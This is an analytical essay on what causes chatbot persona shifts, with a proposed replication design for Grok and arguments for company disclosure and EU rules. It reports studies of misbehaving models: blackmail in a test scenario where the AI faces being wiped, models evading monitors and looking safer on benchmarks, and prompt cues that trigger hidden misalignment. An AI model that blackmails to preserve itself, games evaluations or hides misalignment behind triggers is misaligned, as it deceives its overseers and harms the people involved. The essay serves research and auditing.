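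The prompt described the model's situation, not its character, and was introduced along with a second change, the visible grader. The model it affected had also learned in training to cheat when it was being graded. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognized a test, but Hacker Opus behaved worse when it expected a grade, so asking how such information affects models in general is not very useful.

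*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarizes work in which models trained on descriptions of monitors or test design evaded monitors and looked safer on benchmarks. Training changed the models' weights, so this work doesn't show what the same descriptions would do in a prompt.

### "You are a risk-taker" against "take risks"

Comparisons between describing a trait and ordering the behaviour are also scarce. The most careful recent one, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), changes the model's internal activity instead of its prompt, using a method called activation steering. Researchers feed a model two contrasting sets of text, such as descriptions of a bold person and a cautious one, and record the difference in its internal activity. They then add that difference to the model's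 activity while it does something else.

The advantage is that the model gets exactly the same push in every task. Kocielnik and colleagues applied it while four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered personality questionnaires, and again while the models played two gambling games. In one game the player turns over cards, in the other the player pumps up a balloon, and each further step could win more or lose everything. The push came from one of three kinds of source:

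| Source of the push | Changed risk-taking in the games | Changed answers about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| Instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own earlier choices in the game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |

The descriptions made the models talk like risk-takers but didn't make them gamble more. The instructions did affect the games, but only 32% of that effect remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed cues about quantity, such as a tendency to pick larger numbers. Steering isn't the same as putting words in a system prompt, but they report that the methods ranked in a similar order when they used ordinary prompts.

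The self-preference study fits this pattern, since the identity line had a very large effect on word associations but a small one on hiring advice. *History Anchors* showed that an extra sentence of instruction can have a large effect in bigger models. It is much less clear whether a description alone could have a similar effect on a model's choice of actions.

This matters for interpreting persona shifts because a chatbot's persona consists largely of talk. A description might well be enough to make a search assistant sound wounded or grandiose, but concluding that the assistant would act on its grievances if given access to someone's email requires further evidence. However, Kocielnik and colleagues studied only risk-taking, and only in fairly small models. A trait such as rudeness leaves little room for a difference between what a model says and what it does.

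### Fine-tuning on documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues' main experiments changed the training data. In their best-known test, the model manages email for a company that is about to wipe the model. The model finds out that Kyle, the employee handling the wipe, is having an affair, and it can blackmail him.

The researchers trained models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then used a general set of chats to get the models used to conversation. With a large enough set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed an AI calmly handling a difficult conversation, and none were about blackmail.

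So text describing how an AI behaves can change what a model does in a situation the text never mentions. It is less clear which part of the text caused the change. The documents and stories described a character and explained why it acted as it did, and Kutasov and colleagues found that including reasons made a large difference. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

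A smaller set of chats, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI faced no temptation itself, produced much the same improvement. These chats don't work mainly by telling the model what it is like, though a model may well infer something about its character from giving thoughtful advice.

After the document training, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". The difference persisted after further training on good answers, and was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a great deal about a character called Claude without fully treating that character as itself. This is a problem for any theory that a model takes on a character just by reading a description of it.

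The improvement survived more training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour to several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had been trained on the documents. Those versions continued to perform better than the others.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of another Anthropic team, he warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

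Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. They argue that training on explanations and varied material generalizes better than training on scenarios that resemble the test. They don't claim that describing a good character reliably produces one. A company could train a model on a flattering description of its character, see excellent results on the tests it had in mind, and still find the old behaviour in other situations.

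### Pretraining on stories about AI

Tice and colleagues, whose study came up earlier, went back a stage further and varied the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One of their questions asked the model to design its own successor, either to be loyal to the developers' goals or to keep the model's own. The full results separate the questions that had matching stories from those that had none:

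| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, questions the stories covered | Bad choices, questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The result for good stories is the most convincing. Memorizing the right answers could explain the 9%, but not why bad choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions that no story covered. The stories often showed an AI considering the bad action and then rejecting it, which resembles the reasoning that helped in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

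The second row shows an improvement from 45% to 31% after a broad filter removed nearly everything about AI and other non-human minds, including favourable discussion as well as passages about sinister robots. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing gloomy writing about AI, although people often read the result as proof that such writing makes AI worse.

Adding stories of bad AI is a more direct test, and it produced only the six-point rise on the covered questions. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 51% does not show a consistent preference for bad actions. Part of the rise could also be luck, because each condition had only one full training run, which took about 20,000 GPU hours, though Tice and colleagues cite evidence that results vary little between runs.

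The stories made up only about 1% of the training text, but there were more than seven million of them, with nearly 2,800 for each of 2,671 questions. A few thousand articles about Sydney are unlikely to have a comparable effect through volume alone, although they have the advantage of being about a real chatbot.

After further training, the model that had read about bad AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The model trained on good stories also kept its advantage over the ordinary one. With a system prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

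Later training doesn't always undo the effects of text about bad AI. In other runs, Tice and colleagues added the text only towards the end of pretraining, and some of the models trained on text about bad AI at that stage remained worse after the further training. When a model is trained on a text may therefore matter as much as how often. The weights were different in every row of the table, so none of these results show what effect a warning in a finished product's prompt would have.

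### New personas with no new description

A persona can also change without anyone describing the model differently. The goblin habit spread through weights, as does emergent misalignment, a more alarming case in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area can lead to broad misbehaviour.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the first suggestion was to rob a bank. The same thing happened with o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI rewarded for wrong answers. Before this training, o3-mini's private reasoning sometimes referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterward, it occasionally referred to having a "bad boy persona" instead, a self-description that was not in its prompt.

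OpenAI traced the change in GPT-4o to a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding the pattern to a normal model produced bad behaviour, and subtracting it from the retrained models made them behave better. This is good evidence that something like a character was involved, though no prompt had described one.

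The effect also occurs with traits other than wickedness. Astral Codex Ten describes a related experiment in which researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, and the model then said that a woman's proper place was in the home. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, adding a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and humility to the usual process improved a model's results on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests unrelated to health.

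A bad persona can persist after training appears to have removed it. OpenAI trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after being trained to write insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0%. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such results can be misleading. They trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models answered the standard questions well but could still misbehave when the prompt contained something that resembled the original code training.

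The cue that triggered misaligned answers could be mundane. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 25% when the system prompt asked it to write its answer as a Python string. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. That model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

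A request for a Python string doesn't describe the model. In these experiments, changing the prompt did change the model's character while the weights stayed fixed, but only by cueing something learned from the training data.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same with prompts that did contain descriptions or permissions. They studied inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in context, in the hope that the model won't learn it as a general habit. Their models mostly behaved well without that line, but similar lines could bring the bad behaviour back, including harmless ones and even some with the opposite meaning. So if a chatbot starts behaving badly after a company rewrites its self-description, the cause may be only that the new wording resembles something from training. As with the Nerdy prompt, testing a differently worded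 description with the same meaning would help show whether the wording or the meaning was responsible.

### How much carries over to a product

None of these studies tested the chatbots from the famous episodes under the conditions of those episodes. Tice and colleagues' models and those that Kocielnik and colleagues steered were far smaller than any leading chatbot. There is some evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with a model's size, but nobody knows whether the influence of stories about AI would also grow in a model hundreds of times larger. The self-preference study and *Teaching Claude Why* used commercial models, though newer ones have since replaced them.

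The form of the test matters at least as much. Choosing between two prewritten actions is a much narrower task than holding a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose. A small change in the model's preferences can greatly change which of two options it chooses, but might go unnoticed in free conversation. Conversely, a persona that builds up over 20 turns cannot appear in a single answer.

Blackmail scenarios are richer but fictional, and a model that recognizes this may behave as carefully as Sonnet 4.5 did. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* mentions research that instead replayed conversations from live products, which made its measurements of misbehaviour more accurate. Outsiders seldom have access to many such conversations.

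Commercial post-training is also much more extensive than what Tice and colleagues could afford. They left out reinforcement learning and reasoning training, both now standard at the leading companies. Their good stories might matter less after this additional training, or more if they give it a better starting point, as Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest.

The self-preference finding probably has the strongest case for applying to public chatbots, because the bias first appeared on the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But the researchers could change the identity line only through the API, where the prompt contained little else. On ChatGPT's website, that line sits among OpenAI's other instructions, and sometimes a user's saved memories and search results, any of which might also identify the model. Only OpenAI can change that line while keeping its other instructions the same,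 and test whether ChatGPT still prefers itself.

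## The replication and the disclosures that would settle the question

The same kind of test would work for almost any persona shift, as long as the developer has kept the old parts of the system. Grok's July 2025 shift is a convenient example because xAI has published the lines it blames for it.

### Sixteen versions of Grok

The developer first takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the model whose weights nobody will update, and runs it apart from the live product. It then varies four factors:

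| Factor | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Without the line about telling it like it is | With that line |
| Instructions | Without the order to reflect the tone of the post | With that order |
| Retrieval | Off | On |
| Weights | Snapshot from before the 4 July update | Snapshot from 8 July |

The engagement line has to be divided, with "just like a human" in the first row and "keep it engaging" in the second.

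Testing every combination takes 16 versions of Grok, only a few of which the public saw. Pairs of versions that differ only in self-description give eight estimates of the framing effect, one for each setting of the other three factors. If all eight show roughly the same effect, it doesn't depend on those factors. If the description matters only alongside the order to reflect the tone, or only with the July weights, the effect will appear only in those pairs. xAI's ablation may have covered some of these combinations, but nobody else can tell without published rates. A company that has deleted the old weights can still run the eight versions that use the new ones, though the results will apply only to the new model.

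When retrieval is on, the model should get search results saved at the time, because a live search would now return more than a year of articles about MechaHitler.

The developer should pick conversations at random from the company's logs, rather than use the ones that went viral. It then replays each one up to a user's message and has all 16 versions write the next reply. It should sample separately from before the change and from during the episode, because more hostile users arrived once Grok started misbehaving. It can then measure how the new text affects replies to ordinary traffic separately from how it affects replies to a crowd trying to provoke the bot.

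Logs also contain the bot's own earlier replies, which can carry a persona into the test. Testers can avoid this by starting from the user's opening message and letting each version write all of its own replies. The user's later messages may then no longer fit the new replies, so another model has to play the user, which is less realistic. Running the test both ways would show how much of the effect builds up over a conversation.

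The developer should run the versions in random order on the same servers. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model could differ by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. If the developer tested the old description on one server and the new one on another, it could mistake a difference of that size for a framing effect.

Whoever judges the replies shouldn't know which version produced them. The replies need some editing first, because an opening such as "As Sydney" would reveal the version. The judges also need a definition of "hostile" that the company wrote before it saw any results.

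### Control prompts

Even a clean difference between the old and new descriptions leaves open why the description worked. The way to find out is to add other short texts in its place. For a description of a blunt chatbot, the set might be:

| Added text | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| "You are blunt." | Nothing; this is the self-description under test |
| "Be blunt." | Obedience to an order |
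| "Corvin is blunt." (Corvin being another chatbot) | The mere presence of the word "blunt" |
| "You never sugar-coat." | A cue in the exact wording |
| "Today is Monday." | The effect of adding any text of that length |

Traits that none of the lines mention are more informative than bluntness. The researchers might count how often the model refuses to admit a mistake or volunteers a political opinion. They should also list things that ought to stay the same, such as accuracy in arithmetic. If those change too, the new text may simply have made the model worse.

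Here are some invented results:

| Added text | Blunt replies | Refusals to admit a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is Monday." | 5% | 1.0% |
| "Corvin is blunt." | 6% | 1.1% |
| "Be blunt." | 60% | 1.2% |
| "You are blunt." | 55% | 3.0% |
| "You never sugar-coat." | 50% | 2.8% |

Suppose the order to be blunt makes the model as blunt as the descriptions do, but only the descriptions make it noticeably more stubborn, and a reworded description does this almost as well. That would be good evidence that the model had inferred a character and was acting like it.

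If "Be blunt" had also made the model stubborn, the result would be ambiguous, because the order too could have worked by leading the model to represent itself as a blunt character. The comparison can therefore support an explanation based on character more easily than it can rule one out.

The danger claim needs one more control, because "Experts consider you one of the most dangerous AI systems ever built" may also imply that people are watching. The researchers should include a line such as "Experts read all of your conversations", which mentions being watched but not being dangerous. Replacing "you" with "Corvin" in the danger claim gives the version about another chatbot.

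Comparing 20 descriptions with 20 matching orders would show whether the difference between them is general. One of each isn't enough, because any single wording may have its own quirks.

### How many replies the test needs

The number of replies depends on how rare the behaviour is. If its rate is p₁ under one version and p₂ under another, the number of independent replies needed from each is approximately:

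**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². The 1.960 gives a two-sided test a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. The 0.842 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, at 80%.

For a rise from 1% to 2%, the bracketed term is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,300.

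| Rate under the old version | Rate under the new version | Independent replies from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | About 75 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | About 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

If both rates fall tenfold, the test needs about ten times as many samples. A few dozen screenshots could be enough to establish a change from 1% to 12% if someone had collected them at random, but no plausible number of volunteers using chat windows will detect a change from 0.1% to 0.2%.

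Independence is hard to achieve here. If researchers ask one question 2,300 times, they learn precisely how the model answers that question but very little about how it answers others. Paraphrasing the question only partly solves this. A model that gives an irritable reply to "Why is my code broken?" will probably give one to "What's wrong with my code?" too, so the second reply adds less information than a reply to a new question would.

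The usual correction multiplies the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of paraphrases per question and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 3, and 2,300 replies become 6,900. In Kaplan's data, the correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to about three. Kaplan also points out that a well-known test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions, so its sample size for generalizing to other questions is eight, however many replies researchers collect.

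To estimate the average effect of the description across the 16 versions of Grok, the developer can pool the eight versions that have it and compare them with the eight that don't. Detecting an average rise from 1% to 2% would then take about 290 replies from each version, or roughly 4,600 in all. Detecting the same rise separately in each of the eight pairs would take about 37,000 replies, which is about an hour and a half of traffic at the rate Grok was answering posts in late August 2025.

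### Kaplan's calibrated test

Researchers also have to show that their test would have detected a change if there had been one. Kaplan's October 2026 paper does this better than the earlier studies of chatbot drift, because it treats a set of questions as a measuring instrument that needs calibrating.

The main set has 30 questions, each with six paraphrases, about whether a model would accept more resources, access or independence than its task requires. Another model labels the answers. Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each version of a model answered everything twice. Because the version didn't change between runs, any difference was noise. Across 40 versions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the test wrongly reported a change in two of the 40, as expected with a 5% false alarm rate.

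Kaplan then trained versions of the models on known amounts of harmful data. Each version got 6,000 examples of medical advice, with the harmful share set between none and all. If a test can't detect a large known amount of harmful training, its failure to find anything in a real product is weak evidence that the product has no problem.

The paper also gives the smallest change the test can reliably detect, which is 2.8 standard errors (the sum of 1.960 and 0.842 in the formula). Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Kaplan calculated the standard errors by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. Most of the noise came from the tested models' variability and only 2% to 16% from the judge, so extra money is better spent on more questions than on a better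 judge.

With 30 questions, the test could detect shifts of about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and of about 6.5 to 11 points without reasoning or in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test could therefore detect a dramatic change of character, but a rise in hostile replies from 1% to 2% would be far too small to detect.

The known doses also show how much of the change reasoning can hide. The same weights gave these changes in the share of acceptable answers, compared with a version trained only on correct advice:

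| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | No change | Down 5 points |
| 50% | Down 1 point | Down 15 points |
| 75% | Down 1 point | Down 30 points |
| 100% | Down 12 points | Down 43 points |

In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences at most, hid about four-fifths of the change in the 75% version. A replication should therefore use the product's reasoning setting from the episode and repeat the test with reasoning off, because a new description that seems to do nothing when the model reasons first may still have an effect when it answers directly.

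Kaplan also put harmful material in the conversation instead of the training. Before each question, the unmodified Qwen saw 100 earlier exchanges in which it appeared to have given harmful medical advice. Its answers moved by less than a point, although it failed to finish 55 of 790 questions. This is some evidence against the idea that a model readily takes on whatever character its history suggests. But Kaplan ran this part only with reasoning on, the setting that hid the effects of training.

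None of these experiments changed a self-description, so a persona test would need its own sets of replies with effects of known size. Researchers could make these by replacing a known share of the replies written under a neutral prompt, say 2%, with replies from an openly hostile character. If the judges miss those, they would also miss a real effect of that size.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they affect both sides equally. A new persona changes the style of the replies, so the biases may affect the two sides differently, especially if the judge mistakes swearing for hostility. People should check a sample of the judge's labels from each version, not only a sample from the whole pool.

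### The New York Times replay

The New York Times has come closer to this experiment than most outsiders. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Times reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They gave Grok the system prompts that xAI had used for the public bot on different dates.

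One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May 2025, Grok wouldn't answer without "neutral statistics". With the July prompt telling it to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By the 11 July prompt, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a further Times finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on such topics, which makes the prompts sound less effective than they were. The prompts seem to have moved a large majority of the answers, though not all in the direction Musk wanted.

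The replay used the same questions each time and left out users on X. If the reporters also used the same API model for every prompt, retraining can't explain the differences. The replay is much better evidence than a comparison of old screenshots, and it supports the view that xAI could shift Grok's politics by editing its prompt.

The replay doesn't identify which text was responsible, because the reporters swapped whole prompts. The edits that The Decoder describes are mostly instructions and permissions, such as not to trust the mainstream media blindly. So the replay measured the effect of prompt editing rather than a framing effect.

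The Times also could not recreate the public bot. Grok 4 came out on 9 July, so the May and July prompts probably ran on different weights when they were live. The API test had no reply threads or search results from that week. xAI's published prompts never included the lines it blamed for the MechaHitler posts, so replaying those prompts would have left the lines out.

The counts would be easier to interpret with a null test, in which the May prompt is run twice to show how many of the 41 answers move when nothing has changed. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The grouping by subject makes pure chance less likely, as do some very large changes in individual answers. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by 11 July it said there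 were two.

The Times had something like a neutral control, a version that xAI sells to businesses without these prompts. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, but because it is a separate product, it may also differ from the public bot in other ways.

### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can't run the full experiment without the old weights and logs, but companies could disclose enough to test each premise of the argument from an episode:

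| Disclosure | Premise it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Dated copies of everything the model received as instructions | The self-description changed, and the wording is known |
| An identifier for the exact model and configuration behind each reply, with retrieval and routing logs | Nothing else changed at the same time |
| Rates, with the number of replies checked and the definition used | The behaviour became more frequent |
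| Ablation results for every combination of lines | The change came through the model's picture of itself |

Publishing prompts with their dates would resolve some arguments immediately. After the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, Grok produced what it presented as the text of the rogue instruction. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes this text but warns that it could be a hallucination. It tells Grok to highlight the need for "more primary data" and to remain "skeptical of mainstream narratives" that dismiss the claims about South Africa. If the text is genuine, Grok may have questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust because it applied an instruction about one subject to another, not because its character had changed. xAI could have confirmed or denied this by publishing a few sentences.

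The copies have to include text that other parts of the software add, or they will miss cases like xAI's old instructions. The simplest way to ensure this is to record the complete input just before it reaches the model.

Identifiers matter because models disappear quickly. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how four models chose between startups whose founders differed only in name and university, then returned to the models a year later. Providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the route used for testing. The fourth was still available under the same identifier, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers' notice periods ranged from nothing to six months. Facchini proposes that every API response identify the version that produced it.

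Companies wouldn't need to publish their full retrieval and routing logs. For routing, the daily share of requests sent to each model would often be enough to rule a change in or out. For retrieval, a company could publish a list of the pages its bot fetched most often when users asked the bot about itself.

A rate without a denominator, such as OpenAI's 175% rise in mentions of goblins, has little value. It would be more useful for a company to report, for example, that judges found 31 hostile replies among 40,000 chosen at random on a given day, and to define "hostile". Companies already have the replies, so most of the work would be reading them.

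Ablation tables would be the most valuable disclosure for the question of self-description, because only the company can test the exact system. They should show results for each line of the prompt on its own and for the full prompt with each line removed.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

Current practice falls far short of this. Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 scorecard has 29 questions about what companies disclose after releasing a model, such as whether they log changes in behaviour and whether an outsider can pin an exact version. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

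All nine put some kind of version label on their API models, and seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in a safety evaluation. OpenAI's published GPT-5 evaluation, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as the one from 7 August 2025, and nothing public connects the two sets of names. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, but users cannot check that they are getting this version with the same prompt and filters.

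A single rater assigned the scores, though a co-author audited the evidence. The scorecard measures only what outsiders can see, so a company with excellent private records could score badly. Public information is still the relevant thing to measure for persona shifts, since outsiders are trying to interpret them. But the scorecard doesn't cover the content of system prompts, so a high score would still leave the first premise untested.

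A host can link a reply to the exact model that produced it. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, gives each deployment a content hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if any file changes. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so researchers can record the code during an episode and test the identical version months later.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to log any change to a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy or reasoning budget within a fixed period. This would suit persona shifts well, because companies would have to log a change whether or not they considered it important. However, an entry that reads only "system prompt edited" wouldn't show whether the self-description had changed.

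Contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms, or ban competitive uses in language broad enough to cover it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a legal safe harbour for researchers who test models in good faith, perhaps on the condition that they publish their methods and notify the provider.

### Misuse, trade secrets and privacy

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. For example, a published prompt may help people bypass a chatbot's safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that some in the industry raised this worry after Anthropic released its prompts in 2024, but concludes that the release didn't add much to the threat. Determined attackers often extract prompts anyway, so secrecy mostly hides them from everyone else.

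Some passages of a prompt may be dangerous to publish, such as a list of weapon-making techniques that the model must not discuss. AI Futures Project would let companies redact these if they explain why and have outside experts confirm that the redactions hide nothing else. Lines telling a chatbot that it is witty or blunt should rarely need redacting. Because a company could publish one prompt and use another, AI Futures Project would also protect and reward whistleblowers.

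AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company with time to plan could avoid prompt disclosure by putting a bias into training. It therefore also wants companies to publish their specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Published specifications would help with deliberate changes, but they wouldn't have revealed the goblins, because OpenAI never intended them.

The trade-secret objection has some legal force. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) includes system prompts among the things that can qualify as trade secrets, if a company keeps them secret and their secrecy has commercial value. In the United States, trade secrets count as property under the Constitution, so a company might challenge a law that forces it to reveal them. Its chances would depend partly on whether it had reasonably expected them to stay secret. Lawmakers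 therefore have a reason to set disclosure rules early, before companies can say they have built a business on secrecy.

It is less clear whether a prompt remains protected once the chatbot has recited it. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, is in litigation over this. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) expects the answer to depend on whether obtaining a prompt with trick questions counts as "improper means". Taking a product apart to see how it works is generally legal.

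Hattingh was writing about state bills on catastrophic risk, which let developers redact whatever they considered a trade secret. The article recommends an exception for information the public needs and a procedure for the state to contest redactions. The same approach could work for prompts, although the public has less interest in learning why a chatbot became rude than in preventing a disaster. Its interest in learning why Grok praised Hitler falls somewhere between the two.

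Privacy is the hardest objection to answer because the best version of the experiment replays real conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names doesn't make those conversations anonymous. Some users will also have deleted their conversations. Grok's public threads on X are easier to use, but people delete posts there too.

The company could run the replay on its own servers to avoid handing over any conversations. Outside auditors would write the control prompts and the analysis plan, and would receive only labels and counts. The auditors would need some way to check that the company had followed the plan, such as including their own test conversations in the sample. The company could also ask users for permission to share their chats, though those who agree may not be typical.

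Auditors could test an old model by sending prompts to a retained snapshot without being able to copy it. Storing a snapshot costs far less than keeping it available to the public. A company could keep the weights, the complete prompts and the saved search results for two years, and run the model only when an auditor asks.

The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* reports that the European Commission has already told X to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026. Such an order may preserve old prompts and records of code changes, but it is much less certain to preserve a working copy of the July 2025 model.

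### What EU rules now require

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most laws to requiring these disclosures, but the information would go mainly to regulators. The Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Rules that took effect the same day require chatbots to tell users they are automated, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A chatbot can meet this requirement with any name or personality.

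Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, commits them to updating their documentation when they release new versions of a model, and to keeping the earlier documentation until ten years after the model's release. It doesn't require them to keep the model itself, so an investigator in 2031 might be able to read about a model from 2025 without being able to run it.

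Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* shows that the documentation includes a unique identifier and a list of public versions. But IBF Solutions' copy of the form says that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gets its part only on request. The public gets none of the documentation under this commitment.

The Code's safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, covers system prompts. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that companies that have signed this chapter must include the system prompt in a report to the AI Office. The Code doesn't specify which prompt. Chan argues that it should mean the prompts for all of a company's own products that use the model, because these can differ. Grok's chat prompt, for example, contains a rule on political questions that its API prompt lacks.

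On Chan's reading, the prompts in the report must also match the ones in use. The AI Office could check them against leaked copies, or ask how the company prevents unauthorized edits, which would have been a relevant question for xAI in May 2025. But the requirement exists to help the office assess large-scale risks, so it's unclear how interested the office would be in a change of tone.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta has not. Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, so it has committed to giving the AI Office Grok's system prompt but not to following the Code's version of the documentation rules. The Act's own documentation requirements still apply to every provider.

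The AI Office can demand more. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can do its own evaluation of the model. In principle, it could run an experiment like the one described here, if the company still had the model.

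A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. That requirement might have produced a public account of Grok's behaviour on X. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission is investigating X over sexualized images that Grok generated, and the investigation could decide whether a platform may leave its own chatbot out of these reports.
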